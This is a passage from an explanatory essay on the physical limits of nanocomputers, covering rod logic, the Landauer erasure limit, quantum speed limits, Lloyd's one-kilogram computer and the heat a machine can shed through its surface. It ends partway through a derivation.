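# Physical limits on large networks of nanocomputers, and what they say about the minds that could run on them

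## What a nanocomputer is and what counts as a hard limit

A nanocomputer is a computer whose switching parts are a few nanometres across and built to atomic precision. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a row of about twenty carbon atoms is three nanometres long. Nobody has built such a machine, but engineers have published designs detailed enough to calculate with. The designs raise the question of what would stop a network of enormous numbers of nanocomputers from getting faster and larger without end.

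Much of the reasoning on this dates from the 1990s. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, worked out how fast a machine of a given size can compute when all its waste heat has to leave through its outer surface. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, extended the inquiry to planet-sized computers. In both papers, a large machine faces different limits from a single part. Chemical bonds limit how good a switch a few nanometres wide can be. A brick-sized block of such switches has to shed its heat. In a planet-sized block, signals take a noticeable time to cross and gravity squeezes the core.

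### Bits, operations and heat

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities, usually written 0 and 1. Some physical object has to hold it, such as a wire at high or low voltage or a rod pushed in or pulled out. An operation is one step in which part of the machine sets a bit according to the values of other bits. A computing element is a single switch or memory cell, the smallest part that can hold or change a bit.

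Above absolute zero, molecules move at random, with a typical energy of about kT per molecule, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), kT is 4.1×10⁻²¹ J. An element that holds its bit with an energy of only about kT will soon lose it to this random motion. Sandberg puts the energy of a covalent bond in diamond at 6×10⁻¹⁹ J, roughly 145 times kT. Bonds this strong are why molecules keep their shape at room temperature and could store data.

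Entropy measures how much about a system's microscopic state is beyond anyone's knowledge or control. Frank and Knight define it as the natural logarithm of the number of states the system might be in, so doubling the number of states adds ln 2, or one bit. On their account, the bits in a computer's memory and the disorder in a warm gas are the same kind of thing, and one can turn into the other. When a computer erases a bit, the old value passes into the random motion of the surroundings, along with at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, about 2.9×10⁻²¹ J at room temperature, is called the Landauer limit after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who described it in 1961. Almost all present chips discard information at each step, so they must release at least this much heat for each bit they discard. A reversible computer, in which every step can be undone, is not subject to this limit, and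 physicists know of no minimum heat per operation for such a machine.

### Which limits are hard

The physical limits on shrinking silicon transistors don't necessarily apply to all computers, but people who write about chips use the phrase "fundamental limit" rather freely. Quanta Magazine (2025), for instance, reports that new chips are running into fundamental physical limitations on getting any smaller, which is true of the silicon transistor.

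Claims about hard limits need care, because a limit inferred from a correct physical law can still be wrong. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives an example from chipmaking. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. Even with the best lenses, a 193-nanometre laser should print nothing finer than about 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used that laser for the 45-nanometre generation of chips and every later generation down to 14, in part by distorting the stencil in advance so that the blurred image came out the right shape. The law of diffraction still held, but it did not set the minimum transistor size that had been inferred from it.

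A more recent case concerns voltage. In an ordinary transistor, increasing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts more on the gate, which keeps the operating voltage, and with it the energy per switching event, from falling much further. This minimum looks like a hard limit because it comes from the thermal energy of electrons, but it applies only to one way of switching a current. *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that a transistor made from nanowires gets below it.

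A hard limit is one that follows from known physical law, so better engineering cannot remove it. The speed of light is one, and so is the Landauer limit for any machine that erases bits. The leakage of current through an insulating layer a few atoms thick is an engineering limit, and the cost of designing a new chip is an economic one. Some hard limits depend on what the machine is made of. The strength of chemical bonds limits anything built from molecules, but it would not limit a computer made of the far denser matter found in white dwarf stars, a possibility that Sandberg considers.

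A limit can be hard without being important. Markov distinguishes tight limits, which real machines come close to, from loose ones, which they don't. By his account, two well-known extrapolations from basic physics had Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) lasting another 150 and 600 years, when industry forecasters expected only 10 to 20 because of technology and cost. The two longer estimates may well have been correct as physics, but they were no use to chip designers.

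A machine's speed is limited by how fast its elements can switch, how fast it can shed heat, and how fast signals can cross it. The limit to look for is the lowest of these, called the binding limit, because raising any of the others doesn't make the machine faster. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because the chip would have needed awkward cooling. Single transistors could already switch much faster than that. Sandberg cites one that could switch in 7.8 picoseconds by 1999, which allows nearly 13 GHz even if a clock cycle has to fit ten switchings in a row. Heat was therefore the binding limit. It was an engineering limit, since a better cooling system would have raised it, but the same pattern matters for nanocomputers, because an assembly can be limited to a lower speed than its parts could reach.

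### Rod logic

Applying any of this requires a specific device. The usual choice is rod logic, a mechanical design by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose MIT doctoral thesis was *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) considers rod logic perhaps the best characterised of the mechanical nanocomputers.

The moving part is a rod about one nanometre wide, with knobs on its side, that can slide a short way along its own length. Its two end positions represent 0 and 1. A second knobbed rod crosses it at right angles, and one such crossing in its housing is called an interlock. When the first rod (the input) is in one position, its knob lies clear and the second rod (the output) is free to slide. When the input rod is in the other position, its knob blocks the output rod, which stays put even when the drive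 mechanism pulls on it. The output rod therefore moves only if the input rod has not, which is the logical operation NOT. If two input rods cross the same output rod, the output moves only when neither of them blocks it, which makes a NOR gate. Designers can build any logical function from NOR gates alone, or from the closely related NAND gate that Freitas illustrates.

Memory works in a similar way. In a simplified version of Drexler's register, a ball stores a bit by sitting on one side or the other of a barrier. To clear the register, the mechanism lowers the barrier, which lets the ball wander between the sides, and a spring-loaded rod then pushes it to the 0 side. That push turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat, which is the Landauer limit.

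Frank and Knight take their figures for the example device, an interlock, from Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The interlock occupies 40 cubic nanometres, a cube about 3.4 nanometres on a side, and runs at 10 GHz, or ten billion operations a second. When operated reversibly, it gives off about 2×10⁻²¹ J per operation. This is slightly below the Landauer limit, which is allowed because the device erases nothing. Each interlock would give off 20 picowatts, and a cubic centimetre would hold 2.5×10¹⁹ of them if nothing else took up room.

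These figures come from design calculations rather than measurements, and they vary between sources. Freitas gives 16 cubic nanometres for an interlock and 40 for a register, so Frank and Knight's volume seems to be the register's. Sandberg puts the switching time at around a nanosecond, ten times that of the example device. For energy, Freitas gives 1.3×10⁻²³ J per gate per cycle in a machine clocked at about 1 GHz. The heat a reversible device gives off per operation falls in proportion to its speed, so the example device would give off 2×10⁻²² J at 1 GHz, about 15 times Freitas's figure. Most of this gap may arise because one figure is per rod and the other per interlock, since Drexler's full design has about ten interlocks per rod. A conclusion about the example device is unreliable if a factor of ten in these figures would change it.

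Rod logic is one of several proposed designs. Helical logic, by Ralph Merkle and Drexler, uses a rotating electric field to carry single electrons along helical paths. By its designers' analysis, it gives off about 10⁻²⁷ J per operation at 10 GHz, but that figure is for a temperature of 1 K and switches 250,000 times the volume of the example device. The quantum transistor, also analysed by Merkle, passes a packet of 100 electrons through a transistor about 10 nanometres across and gives off about 3×10⁻²¹ J at 1 GHz. Quantum-dot cells store a bit in the arrangement of their electrons and pass it to neighbouring cells by electric repulsion, with a predicted settling time of picoseconds. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) replaces the sliding parts of earlier mechanical designs with bars that pivot.

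### What exists in 2026

Laboratories have so far made only pieces of a nanocomputer. Freitas describes two from 1996. At IBM in Zurich, James Gimzewski and colleagues used the tip of a scanning microscope to push ball-shaped carbon molecules, each about a nanometre wide, back and forth along a step in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. Another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and operated it with a similar instrument. Both devices needed a vastly larger machine to move them.

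Getting from a working part to a working computer is harder than it looks. Xue and Ratner, in *Molecular Electronics*, point out that only relays, vacuum tubes and two families of transistor have ever been used to build general-purpose digital computers, despite decades of ingenious alternatives. A researcher in a laboratory can pick a few good devices and tune them by hand, but a computer needs millions of slightly different devices to pass signals to one another through thousands of steps. Each device has to restore a weakened signal to full strength, drive several others, and remain unaffected by what those others do. Most proposed devices fail at least one of these tests. This is a serious practical objection to building nanocomputers, but it doesn't change the hard limits.

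Reversible computing has got further, though in ordinary silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank, of Frank and Knight, now works. In an August 2025 test, it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ice River is a proof of concept, and its parts are far larger than molecules.

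Conventional chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts today's chips at more than a thousand times the limit. That figure is best read as a lower bound, because *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy of switching one logic gate at 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J, or 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. Sending a bit across the chip takes more energy than switching any gate, at about 6×10⁻¹³ J, or some 200 million times the limit. Frank and Knight's figure for a commercial chip of 1997 works out at about five million times the limit per switching event, and teaching notes from the University of Cambridge put the mainstream silicon of 2016 to 2018 at about a million. Chip designers can therefore still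 cut energy use by several factors of ten before the Landauer limit constrains them, whereas nanocomputers would operate close to it from the start.

### The claim in four steps

The claim at issue is that hard limits show up in the large network well before they show up in the single device. It runs as follows:

1. Chemistry limits a single molecular element, and holds it far below the bounds that quantum theory and relativity would allow.
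2. A machine makes heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface.
3. Signals take time to travel, and wiring takes up space.
4. So the first hard limits a builder meets come from networking many elements together.

Frank and Knight supply the analysis behind the second step and much of the third. Sandberg supplies material for all four steps, and observes that size matters little in small systems but that signal delay, mass and heat constrain large ones. Neither paper sets out the argument in these steps.

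The second step holds to some extent even at very small sizes. Freitas notes that a microscopic robot often uses most of its power for computing rather than for chemical or mechanical work. Drexler's benchmark computer packs a million interlocks into a cube 400 nanometres on a side and draws only about 60 nanowatts, but a cubic centimetre filled with copies of it would give off about a megawatt of heat.

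If the strength of a chemical bond counts as a hard limit for anything made of molecules, then even a single molecular element has a hard limit. The claim that hard limits arise only in large networks therefore holds only if it means binding limits, the ones that determine how fast the machine can run. The question is whether heat or delay would force a large machine to run its elements below the top speed that chemistry sets.

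Stated that way, the conclusion also has to specify a size. Drexler's benchmark computer is already a network of a million elements, and it works on paper with coolant flowing through it. The conclusion is true only if, at some larger size, the limit set by heat or delay falls below the limit set by chemistry, and it is interesting only if somebody might want to build a network that large.

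## How small and how fast a single computing element can be

The most important properties of a single computing element are how much space it takes up and how many times a second it can change state. If it is built from molecules, both depend on the size of atoms and the strength of the bonds between them.

### Atoms per bit

The most compact memory anyone has designed in detail is a pattern of atoms along a molecule. In Drexler's version the molecule is fluorinated polyethylene, and a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a given carbon stands for 0 or 1. Allowing for packing and for the machinery that reads the chain, Drexler estimated about 10 atoms per bit, which Sandberg converts to about 5×10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Ten atoms per bit at the full density of diamond would give 1.8×10²², so Sandberg's conversion is conservative. Existing molecules use about three times as many atoms per bit,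 with 32 for DNA and 29 for a molecular switch that Sandberg cites.

*Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) examines whether one atom could hold several bits. The spin of the nucleus holds one bit, and the choice among a few hundred reasonably stable isotopes adds at most about eight more. Excited nuclei could hold more, but they are radioactive, and the vibrations of an atom in a solid leak away into whatever supports it. Frank said he would be surprised to see stable storage above about 10 bits per cubic ångström (a cube a tenth of a nanometre on a side) within a century. That is still 2,000 times Sandberg's figure, so the density limit for ordinary matter is quite uncertain.

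An element that switches needs more room than one that only stores. According to Markov, the spacing of atoms limits even radical designs to about one device per nanometre of length. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003) reached a similar size in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* by modelling a switch as one electron in either of two wells separated by an energy barrier. With the barrier at its smallest useful height, kT ln 2, the uncertainty principle sets a minimum width of about 1.5 nanometres and a minimum switching time of about 0.04 picoseconds. If the barrier is narrower than about 5 nanometres, the electron begins to tunnel, or pass through the barrier without enough energy to climb it, and the barrier has to be higher to compensate.

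Tunnelling becomes much less likely as the mass of the moving particle increases, and a single carbon atom is 22,000 times as heavy as an electron. Tunnelling therefore has little effect on rod logic, which moves whole rods of atoms. The example device occupies 40 cubic nanometres, which is 40 times the volume of a device one nanometre on a side and would hold about 200 stored bits at Sandberg's density.

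### Barriers and errors

A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates the two positions of the part that stores it. Random thermal motion can carry the part over the barrier, with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At a height of kT ln 2 the probability is one half, and Zhirnov and colleagues point out that the element then stores nothing. At 10 kT the probability is about 1 in 22,000. At 10⁻¹⁹ J, which Sandberg gives as the rough depth of the energy wells of molecular bonds, it is about 1 in 30 billion.

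If each operation gives thermal motion one chance to cause an error, a probability of one in 30 billion means that an element running at 10 GHz makes an error about every three seconds. A litre of the example device would contain 2.5×10²² elements and perform 2.5×10³² operations a second. Limiting the whole litre to one error a second requires a barrier of about 75 kT, or 3.1×10⁻¹⁹ J, which is about half the energy of a carbon bond in diamond. Strong bonds are therefore good enough but weak ones are not, and the margin is narrower than for most of the limits in this subject.

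The required barrier grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A machine a million times larger than the litre needs just 14 kT more, so thermal errors are not what makes big networks difficult. A high barrier also doesn't have to mean a lot of heat, because a reversible element can recover most of the energy it uses to move a part. Correcting an error does release heat, because it erases information, but errors are rare when the wells are deep.

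### Sound and bond energy

A mechanical element cannot respond until a push has travelled through it, which happens at the speed of sound. In diamond that is about 17 kilometres a second, so a push crosses the 3.4 nanometres of the example device in 0.2 picoseconds. That would allow about 5×10¹² changes a second, 500 times the 10 GHz of Drexler's design. Sandberg mentions simulated molecular gears that turn up to 10¹¹ times a second, which is 10 times Drexler's rate and about a fiftieth of the limit.

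The strength of chemical bonds, not the speed of sound, limits how fast elements that move electrons instead of atoms can run. Quantum theory associates a frequency f with an energy hf, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. At 10¹⁵ changes a second this energy is 6.6×10⁻¹⁹ J, slightly more than the energy of a carbon bond in diamond, and Sandberg concludes that above this rate a molecular system starts to break up. Frank gets nearly the same figure by calculating how fast an electron could switch with one electronvolt of energy (1.6×10⁻¹⁹ J, a typical energy in chemistry). The example device runs 100,000 times slower than this limit.

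### The quantum speed limit

Frank's calculation uses a general theorem. In quantum theory two states are fully distinguishable only if they are orthogonal, which means that a system prepared in one of them has no chance of turning up in the other. A bit that flips from a definite 0 to a definite 1 moves between two such states. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, needs a time of at least

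t ≥ h/4E

to reach a state orthogonal to the one it started in.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let pₙ be the probability of finding energy Eₙ. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h),

and the two are orthogonal when S(t) is zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over all the energies gives

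Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Earlier theorems limited how fast a system could flip using the spread of its energy instead of its average. A system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so these theorems did not rule out an arbitrarily fast flip. Margolus and Levitin ruled it out with a limit based on average energy. They also showed that a system passing through a long series of distinct states, as a computer does, can sustain only half the rate of one that flips back and forth between two. This sustained limit is 2E/h, or about 3×10³³ operations a second for each joule.

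A system in an equal superposition of zero energy and energy 2E reaches the limit, flipping in exactly h/4E. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches it, and shows that a state with some probability of being found in every possible configuration never can. Thermal noise produces states of this kind, so a warm switch always takes at least slightly longer than the limit.

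The theorem hardly constrains the example device, because flipping 10¹⁰ times a second requires an energy of only 1.7×10⁻²⁴ J, about 1/2,500 of kT. The element must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat. An element that can use the full energy of a diamond bond could flip at most 3.6×10¹⁵ times a second, which is close to Sandberg's ceiling. The quantum and chemical limits are therefore nearly the same for a molecule, since its bonds determine how much energy it can use without falling apart, and that energy sets the maximum rate under the theorem.

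### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The calculated rate is much higher if it includes the energy of the machine's mass. Hans Bremermann made an early estimate of this kind in 1962. Setting the energy mc² equal to hf gives a rate of mc²/h, or 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram. The formula looks like a rough version of the Margolus–Levitin limit, but Bremermann meant it to apply to the communication of bits, and critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle.

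Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* redoes the calculation with the newer theorem for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. The computer's total energy, mc², is 9×10¹⁶ J, so 4E/h is 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. This figure does not depend on the design, because dividing the energy among more elements makes each one slower but leaves the total rate unchanged.

To estimate the memory capacity, Lloyd calculated how much entropy a litre could contain if all of that energy, E, were radiation. The radiation would have a temperature T of 5.87×10⁸ K and an entropy of 4E/3T. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.1×10³¹ bits, each of which could change about 10¹⁹ times a second. Lloyd compares the contents of such a memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and notes that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output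 of the Sun, to pass through the surface of the litre.

There is an even more generous limit on memory, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. The number of bits I in a region of radius R containing energy E satisfies

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2),

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. The formula depends on nothing about the technology, and it holds even when gravity is strong. For a ball of one kilogram and one litre it allows about 1.6×10⁴² bits, some 75 billion times Lloyd's figure. For the example device, which stores one bit, it allows about 10¹³. Frank notes that black holes are the only things known to reach the bound. A machine one metre in radius that did so would have roughly the mass of Saturn.

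Lloyd also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole. It would still perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second, on 3.8×10¹⁶ bits. But it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations, a number that a litre of rod logic would reach in half a second.

| Machine | Elements or bits | Operations per second | State of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example device, one litre | 2.5×10²² | 2.5×10³² | solid at room temperature |
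| Ordinary matter, one kilogram, one bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | about 10²⁵ | about 10⁴⁰ | solid |
| Lloyd's computer, one kilogram in one litre | 2.1×10³¹ | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | radiation at 5.9×10⁸ K |
| Black hole, one kilogram | 3.8×10¹⁶ | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | horizon 1.5×10⁻²⁷ m in radius |

Lloyd's computer outperforms the example device by a factor of about 2×10¹⁸, and the second row of the table helps explain this gap. Ordinary matter with a bit on every nucleus, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second, would outperform the example device by a factor of about 4×10⁷, with a factor of 400 from having more elements and 100,000 from running them faster. Engineers could in principle pursue this part of the gap, though nobody knows how to control every nucleus in a solid at that rate. The remaining factor of about 5×10¹⁰ comes from turning the computer's own mass into usable energy, which no solid object survives.

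### Denser matter

The forms of matter found in dead stars lie between ordinary solids and Lloyd's fireball. In a white dwarf, gravity packs atomic nuclei into a lattice with a density of up to a million grams per cubic centimetre. Sandberg suggests storing bits in such a lattice as a pattern of carbon-12 and carbon-13 nuclei, which would allow up to 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre. It is less clear whether the lattice could also process the bits. One possibility is to let the spins of neighbouring nuclei interact, much as electrons do in quantum-dot cells.

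Neutron stars are even denser. Sandberg's upper bound for nuclear matter is 10⁴⁰ bits per cubic centimetre, at a few particles per bit, but it assumes a density of 10¹⁷ grams per cubic centimetre. At the normal density of nuclear matter, which Frank gives as 2.7×10¹⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, even one bit per particle gives less than 2×10³⁸ bits. The more serious problem is that most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, which has no fixed structure to write on. Mixtures of nuclear matter and free quarks might form droplets, rods and sheets, but nobody knows whether these would be stable enough to hold data, particularly at low temperature, so for now these figures are of very little use as estimates of what a computer could do.

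### Objections to the ultimate bounds

Rolf Landauer distrusted this style of argument. Sandberg quotes him as saying that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin and persuade a lunch companion that it limits computing, and that "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Sandberg gives no source for the remark, but it fits what Landauer (1994) wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, that quick estimates of the ultimate limits of computing had been consistently wrong. In the 1950s physicists widely assumed that every logical step must release about kT of heat. Landauer corrected this in 1961 with the limit on erasure, but he assumed that computers could not avoid erasing information. In 1971 Charles Bennett explained to him that they could, and Landauer took months to be convinced.

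The Margolus–Levitin theorem is a proven limit on how fast a system can move between distinct states. It limits computing speed only if every operation produces a new distinct state, and *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that this assumption is false.

Jordan's counterexample is a quantum computer with two parts, one that holds the data and a clock that counts how many of the program's G operations have been done. The clock's state is a wave spread over about G readings at once, and wherever the clock reads x, the data have undergone the first x operations. The wave moves along the readings like a free particle, from idle steps placed before the program to idle steps placed after it. When it arrives, the computer has carried out all G operations, but as a whole it has passed through only about three distinct states, however large G is.

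A broad wave has little energy. In the basic version, the energy falls as 1/G² while the rate of operations falls only as 1/G, so operations per second per joule grow without limit as G increases. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but all the timings shift together, and the order of the operations is certain.

So 2E/h is not a strict cap on operations, and neither is Lloyd's 5.4×10⁵⁰. But raising the actual rate without limit in Jordan's scheme requires forces between its parts that grow with the length of the program, and whether any scheme can avoid this is an open question. It is also unknown whether such a low-energy computer could tolerate noise and imperfect construction. Jordan suggests that a real speed limit depends on physical constraints besides energy, such as a maximum density of elements and a maximum signal speed. The least time for an operation between neighbours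 is then the distance between them divided by the signal speed. At the example device's spacing and the speed of light, this is about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds.

Bounds like Lloyd's are also loose, according to Markov, who finds that limits based on space and signal time are generally tighter than those based on energy and time. The example device fits this pattern, running 10⁵ times slower than the energy of chemical bonds would allow, but only 500 times slower than sound could cross it. The bound becomes loose when the formula counts energy the machine cannot use, not because the theorem is at fault. Lloyd points out that quantum computers using nuclear spins already flip their bits as fast as the theorem permits, given the tiny energy with which each spin interacts with the magnetic field.

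### Chemistry as the limit on one element

Chemistry does limit a molecular element, as the first step of the claim said, but that limit is far below what quantum theory and relativity allow only if the whole mass of the machine counts as usable energy. Given just the energy of a chemical bond, quantum theory allows roughly 10¹⁵ changes a second, the same rate that Sandberg derives from chemistry.

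The chemical limit of 10¹⁵ changes a second is also best treated as a rough guide, because it comes from E = hf, the sort of reasoning that Landauer warned about and Jordan found a way around. The limit for mechanical elements is firmer because it follows from the speed of sound and the size of the part, which must be at least a few atoms across. For an element the size of the example device, the limit is about 5×10¹² changes a second. Rod logic as Drexler designed it runs well below that, so 10 GHz is a design choice rather than a hard limit, even for a mechanical computer.

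## Heat and the surface through which it must leave

A single interlock running at 10 GHz gives off 20 picowatts, which its surroundings can easily absorb. In a solid block of interlocks, the heat from each one has to travel outward past others, and it can leave the block only through the surface. A better design might reduce the part of this heat that comes from friction, but any machine that discards information must still give off at least as much heat as the Landauer limit requires.

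### Why erasing a bit makes heat

The known laws of motion are reversible. The complete state of an isolated system determines its past as well as its future, so two different states can never become the same state. Frank and Knight point out that this also holds in quantum mechanics, where the wavefunction evolves reversibly, and that black holes were the only case physicists still argued about.

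Resetting a memory cell to 0 seems to break this rule, because the cell ends up at 0 whether it started at 0 or 1. The old value must therefore survive outside the cell, in the random motion of molecules in the machine and its surroundings. Suppose that before the reset these molecules could be in any of N states. Afterwards there must be at least 2N possibilities, N for each value the cell might have held, so the entropy of the surroundings has risen by ln 2. Temperature is by definition the energy it takes to add one unit of entropy (T = dE/dS). In ordinary units, then, the surroundings must absorb at least

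E = kT ln 2.

The same goes for any operation whose output doesn't determine its inputs. A NOR gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a machine that keeps only the output discards information.

Running the computer below room temperature does not reduce the total heat released. At a lower temperature T, erasing a bit releases only kT ln 2, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat up to the 300 K of the surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the heat by 300/T, which brings the total back to the room-temperature figure. For very small electronic switches, Zhirnov and colleagues calculate that cooling increases the total, because part of the switching energy is needed to prevent tunnelling and does not shrink with temperature. A colder place to put the heat would help. The coldest one of unlimited capacity is the microwave background of space, at about 3 K,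 where the limit is 3×10⁻²³ J per bit.

### Tests of the limit

For half a century nobody could measure so little heat. The first test came in 2012, from a group in Lyon, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group's memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam switched between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two wells in which the bead could sit. At full laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead stayed in the same well for about 50 minutes on average.

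To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was only 2.2 kT high, moved the water cell so that the drag of the water pushed the bead towards the 0 well, and turned the laser back up. They repeated this a few hundred times for each duration of the push, and calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's path. Slower pushes produced less heat. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. Each measured point had an uncertainty of 0.15 kT.

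The test was less clean than this agreement suggests. The group averaged only over runs in which the bead ended up in the correct well, and tuned the force by hand so that this happened in at least 95 percent of runs. Some runs gave off less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat. These runs don't violate the limit, because it applies only to the average.

Other groups have since used other kinds of memory. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used magnetic bits because they are closer than a floating bead to something a computer might use. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing anything and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2, which indicates that the minimum applies to erasure and not to operating a device in general. According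 to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasing a bit can take less work than kT ln 2 when the memory's two wells differ.

The Lyon laboratory has also measured how much work fast erasure takes. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springy beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second, and a feedback circuit that creates the two wells electrically. Slow erasure, over about a fifth of a second, had already matched the limit to within 1 percent on this kind of device. For the new work, they trained a neural network in simulation to find efficient ways of moving the wells, then tested them on the real beam. When the erasure took much longer than the beam's relaxation time of about two milliseconds, the extra work above the limit was proportional to 1/duration. In faster erasures,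 the beam warmed up because it had no time to pass its heat to the air, and the theoretical minimum rose from kT ln 2 to kT plus a term still proportional to 1/duration.

The heat from erasing a bit approaches the Landauer limit only when the erasure is slow compared with the time the element takes to settle. An element that erases a bit ten billion times a second will therefore come close to the limit only if it settles in much less than a tenth of a nanosecond.

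In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit on a similar beam with 78 percent of kT ln 2, which is below the limit. Their feedback circuit switched wells slightly late, after the beam had passed the midpoint, and each late switch drew some energy out of the beam and cooled it. The circuit acted as a Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers entropy by watching molecules and reacting to what it sees. It had to keep a record of which well the beam had come from, and erasing that record also takes energy. Dago and Bellon therefore conclude that the limit still holds. They note that with a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero, and the energy needed to erase the record, which is not counted in that measurement, would be exactly kT ln 2.

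### The dispute over the proof

These experiments show that particular memories obey the limit. Philosophers of physics have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone has proved that all memories must obey it.

The most persistent critic is John Norton of the University of Pittsburgh. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) separates two meanings of "erasure". In both, a single procedure resets the memory, whatever it held. Strong erasure also leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the memory held, while weak erasure may leave them slightly different, such as a little warmer if it held a 1. Norton accepts that strong erasure must create entropy. Weak erasure need not, because the old value still exists in the surroundings and no two states have merged. He illustrates this with a molecule trapped in the left or right half of a box. After a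 quarter turn of the box, the molecule's left-right position is the same in both cases, but its height now shows which half it was in. Norton admits he knows of no procedure for the more interesting case, where the only trace is a slight difference in heating.

His other objection is that the minimum heat that matters is larger than kT ln 2. Random motion can push a molecular process backwards as well as forwards, so the process will finish reliably only if its end state is much more probable than its starting state. Making the end state 20 times as probable requires creating k ln 20 of entropy, more than four times the k ln 2 for erasing a bit. Norton's *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* presents this as a no-go result, in which fluctuations prevent thermodynamically reversible processes from completing at molecular scales. The minimum heat released by a computation would then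 depend on how many steps it takes, whether or not any of them erases a bit.

Wayne Myrvold, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, replied with a proof that takes fluctuations into account. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the entropy that a reset creates beyond recovery when the memory starts at 0 and at 1. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, derives from statistical mechanics that

exp(−δ₀/k) + exp(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

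Resetting a 0 and resetting a 1 must each create some entropy, and the average of the two amounts is at least k ln 2. A designer can make one amount small only by making the other large. If resetting a 0 creates just 0.1k of entropy, for example, resetting a 1 must create at least 2.35k. The proof does not assume that reversible processes exist. Myrvold argues separately that fluctuations do not stop a process from coming as close to reversible as anyone likes, provided that heat and work are averaged over many runs.

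Norton and Myrvold describe their analyses as compatible in a joint note, although this last point appears to contradict Norton directly. Much of the difference seems to come from how they treat the fields and pistons that drive the memory. Myrvold takes them as given from outside, while Norton includes them in the system, where their own random motion also has to be overcome.

Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, finds more merit in a different objection. Norton and John Earman argue that Landauer's principle is not much use for defending the second law of thermodynamics against Maxwell's demon, because the principle depends on that law. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect estimates of how hot a computer will get, which can assume the second law.

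For a machine that discards bits, the dispute is mostly about how far the heat released per discarded bit exceeds kT ln 2. If Norton is right about fluctuations, each step releases several times that amount, even in a reversible machine.

### The surface law

A machine that discards bits can store them for a while as disorder in its own material, which is what happens when it warms up. But every material melts or breaks down at some density of entropy, so in the long run the bits have to leave as fast as the machine produces them. Suppose that whatever carries them out can hold ρ bits per cubic centimetre and moves at v centimetres a second. Each square centimetre of surface then passes at most F = ρv bits a second. Let A be the area of the enclosing surface, the smallest convex surface around the machine. The rate R at which the machine can go on discarding bits satisfies

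R ≤ ρvA.

This formula does not include volume. If an irreversible machine is already at the limit and its builder doubles its height, width and depth, it will have eight times as many elements but can discard bits only four times as fast, so the average element has to run at half the speed.

For a flat slab that loses heat through one face, the thickness at which this begins is easy to work out. With n elements per cubic centimetre, each performing f operations a second and discarding S bits per operation, a slab can run at full speed up to a thickness of

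d = F/(nfS).

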